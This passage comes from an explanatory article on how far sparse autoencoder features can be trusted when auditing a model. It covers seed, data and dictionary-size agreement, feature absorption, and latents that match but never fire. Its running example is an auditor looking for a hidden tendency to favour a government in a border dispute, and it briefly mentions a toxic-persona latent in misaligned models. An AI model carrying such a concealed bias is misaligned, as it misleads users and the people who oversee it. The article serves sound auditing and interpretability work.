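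The size of the data set determines how many examples of the behaviour each SAE is trained on. A feature that occurs once per million tokens appears about five times in 5 million tokens and 500 times in 500 million. Five SAEs trained on the smaller set with different seeds would all have the same shortage of examples.

Changing the kind of text also has a large effect, and it seems to change a dictionary more than a new seed does. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) studied two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, some of which overlapped. Between 26% and 59% of the latents had a decoder match in an SAE trained on a different collection. They also retrained three dictionaries of other sizes on one of the models, Gemini, changing only the seed. Between 54.5%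 and 91.8% of those latents matched, depending on the dictionary's size.

As a baseline, Peng and colleagues compared the directions that principal component analysis finds in each collection. At most 15% of these matched, and the median was 1%. So the SAEs don't agree simply because the collections vary along the same main directions, and a latent that recurs in different text is less likely to be a quirk of one collection.

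But this check is also biased against rare features. Peng and colleagues measured how often each latent fired in both collections and took the lower of the two frequencies. In a random pair of one matched and one unmatched latent, this lower frequency is higher for the matched latent 84–93% of the time. An auditor who kept only latents that recur across collections would therefore favour features that are common in all of them. The audit could miss a feature for questions about the border dispute, which might be common in news articles but almost absent from textbooks.

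### Changing the dictionary size

Peng and colleagues also trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, and looked for latents that persist, meaning that they have a match in every larger dictionary. The table compares this with agreement between two seeds at the same size, for Gemini:

| Latents | Matched with a new seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
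| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

The second column doesn't measure quality consistently, because the smallest dictionary has to match eight larger ones, while the largest in the table has to match only two. The results also don't show how many latents passed both tests. In the dictionary with 32,768 latents, the share that passed both could be anywhere from 3% to 48.5%.

Their theory explains why some latents would persist. It assumes that each activation is a sparse sum of fixed true features, which the paper calls atoms. If pᵢ is the share of texts in which atom i is active, and the atoms are in order of frequency, a well-trained dictionary with m latents is guaranteed to recover atom i when

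pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the total frequency of the atoms that would be left out if the dictionary held only the m most common ones, and C is a constant. A larger dictionary makes this sum smaller, so the guarantee covers rarer atoms. The dictionary must also have a suitable sparsity.

However, the number of atoms the theorem covers grows slowly with dictionary size. If atom frequencies fall as 1/i² and C is 1, the sum is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the theorem covers about the √m most common atoms. A dictionary of 16,384 latents gives 128 atoms, and one of 131,072 gives 362. SAEs recovered many more atoms in simulations than the theorem guarantees, but the theorem offers little assurance about a rare atom.

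Larger dictionaries are therefore more useful for finding rare features than for filtering them. The auditor's feature might have no latent in a small dictionary, whatever the seed, but have its own in a large one. Keeping only latents that persist across dictionary sizes would discard a feature that first appears in the largest one. This filter also favours latents that fire often. In Gemini dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a persistent latent fired more often than a non-persistent one in 80–82% of random pairs.

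A different size can also reveal gaps in a latent that already looks convincing. Peng and colleagues followed the Gemini latent for words starting with "a" and measured how often it fired on words with four particular beginnings:

| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, more specific latents have taken over many of the words. Feature absorption causes this kind of gap, which could recur with every seed at that size. In this example, the gap disappeared when the researchers let as many latents fire in the smaller dictionaries as in the largest.

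The number of active latents is therefore also worth varying. In the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 latents, raising the active number from 32 to 128 left 72% of latents with a match, compared with 87% for a new seed. With 32,768 latents, raising the active number from 64 to 128 left 50% with a match, compared with 54.5% for a new seed.

All these experiments used embedding models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the internal activations of language models. Rare behaviours in a chat model might follow a different pattern.

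### Latents that match but never fire

A latent that recurs across seeds, data and sizes may still not do what its direction suggests. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests this on a small synthetic network with 32 known input features but only eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features well and dropped the rest. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on its activations, each with 128 latents. One had a well-chosen k of 4, and the other had a deliberately poor k of 13.

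A feature counted as recovered if a latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. For each recovered feature, Bal ran 500 inputs that contained only that feature and checked whether the matched latent fired. The good SAE recovered all 22 features, but two of the matched latents never fired, even though both had a cosine similarity above 0.999. The poor SAE recovered 18 features, and three of the matched latents never fired.

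The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, up to 77%, for a degraded SAE. It comes from an earlier run in which 17 of the 22 best-matching latents never fired. Only one of those 17 had passed the 0.90 threshold, so the smaller numbers are the relevant ones for an auditor who looks only at close matches.

These failures occurred because the network represented some pairs of features by nearly opposite directions and the matching ignored the sign. It therefore matched one latent to both features in a pair, although the latent could fire for only one of them because it couldn't fire negatively. The SAE may have used another latent for the opposite feature, which a comparison that kept the sign could have found. PW-MCC also ignores the sign, so an auditor who matches latents that way could make the same mistake.

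Bal trained only one SAE per setting in this test, so it doesn't show whether the same failures recur across seeds. But the opposite directions are part of the network, so every new SAE would encounter them.

The latents that did not fire could still steer the network. When Bal pushed the activations in the opposite direction to one latent, the intended feature rose 310 times as much as the other features moved on average. Removing that latent had no effect on the feature, because the latent was already inactive. An auditor who wants to use a latent to detect a behaviour therefore needs to check that it fires when the behaviour occurs, even if steering with it works. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent became more active in misaligned models and also changed behaviour when they steered with it.

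Bal ran a similar test on a public SAE for GPT-2 with 83 concepts, each defined by eight prompts that contained it and eight that did not. Only seven concepts had a latent that passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those latents never fired. Seven is too few to estimate a rate. One latent was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so being the closest match to a suspicious concept is a weak reason to give a latent that label.

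### What the auditor could add to five seeds

Changing the training text would help the auditor most if it made the behaviour more common. If questions about the border dispute appear once in 10,000 tokens instead of once in a million, 500 million tokens contain 50,000 examples instead of 500. If this raises the chance that a run finds the feature from 0.2 to 0.6, there is a 99% chance that at least one of five runs finds it but only an 8% chance that all five do, so the auditor still should not require a match in every run. Checking the latent on ordinary text would show whether it responds there too.

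A larger dictionary could give the feature its own latent if the original size left no room for it. Varying the number of active latents would help show whether a promising latent mixes several features or has gaps. For both purposes, a run with a new setting can reveal something that another run with the old setting can't.

The auditor next checks whether each candidate fires on examples of the behaviour. This requires only running the examples through the model and the SAE, so the auditor can check the whole union. A candidate that never fires on these examples can't be used to detect the behaviour, however often it recurs.

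For each candidate latent that fires, the auditor can remove its contribution, with a random vector as a control, and see whether the model stops favouring the government. Asking about other disputes shows whether the effect is specific. Steering shows whether the latent can produce the favouritism where it would not normally occur. A latent from a single run that passes these tests on new questions is good evidence of a mechanism behind the behaviour, even if the other four SAEs have no match for it.

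If no candidate passes, the auditor can't conclude that the model is safe. Five runs will all miss a feature with a reappearance probability of 0.2 about a third of the time, and they will always miss a feature that their shared settings prevent them from learning.
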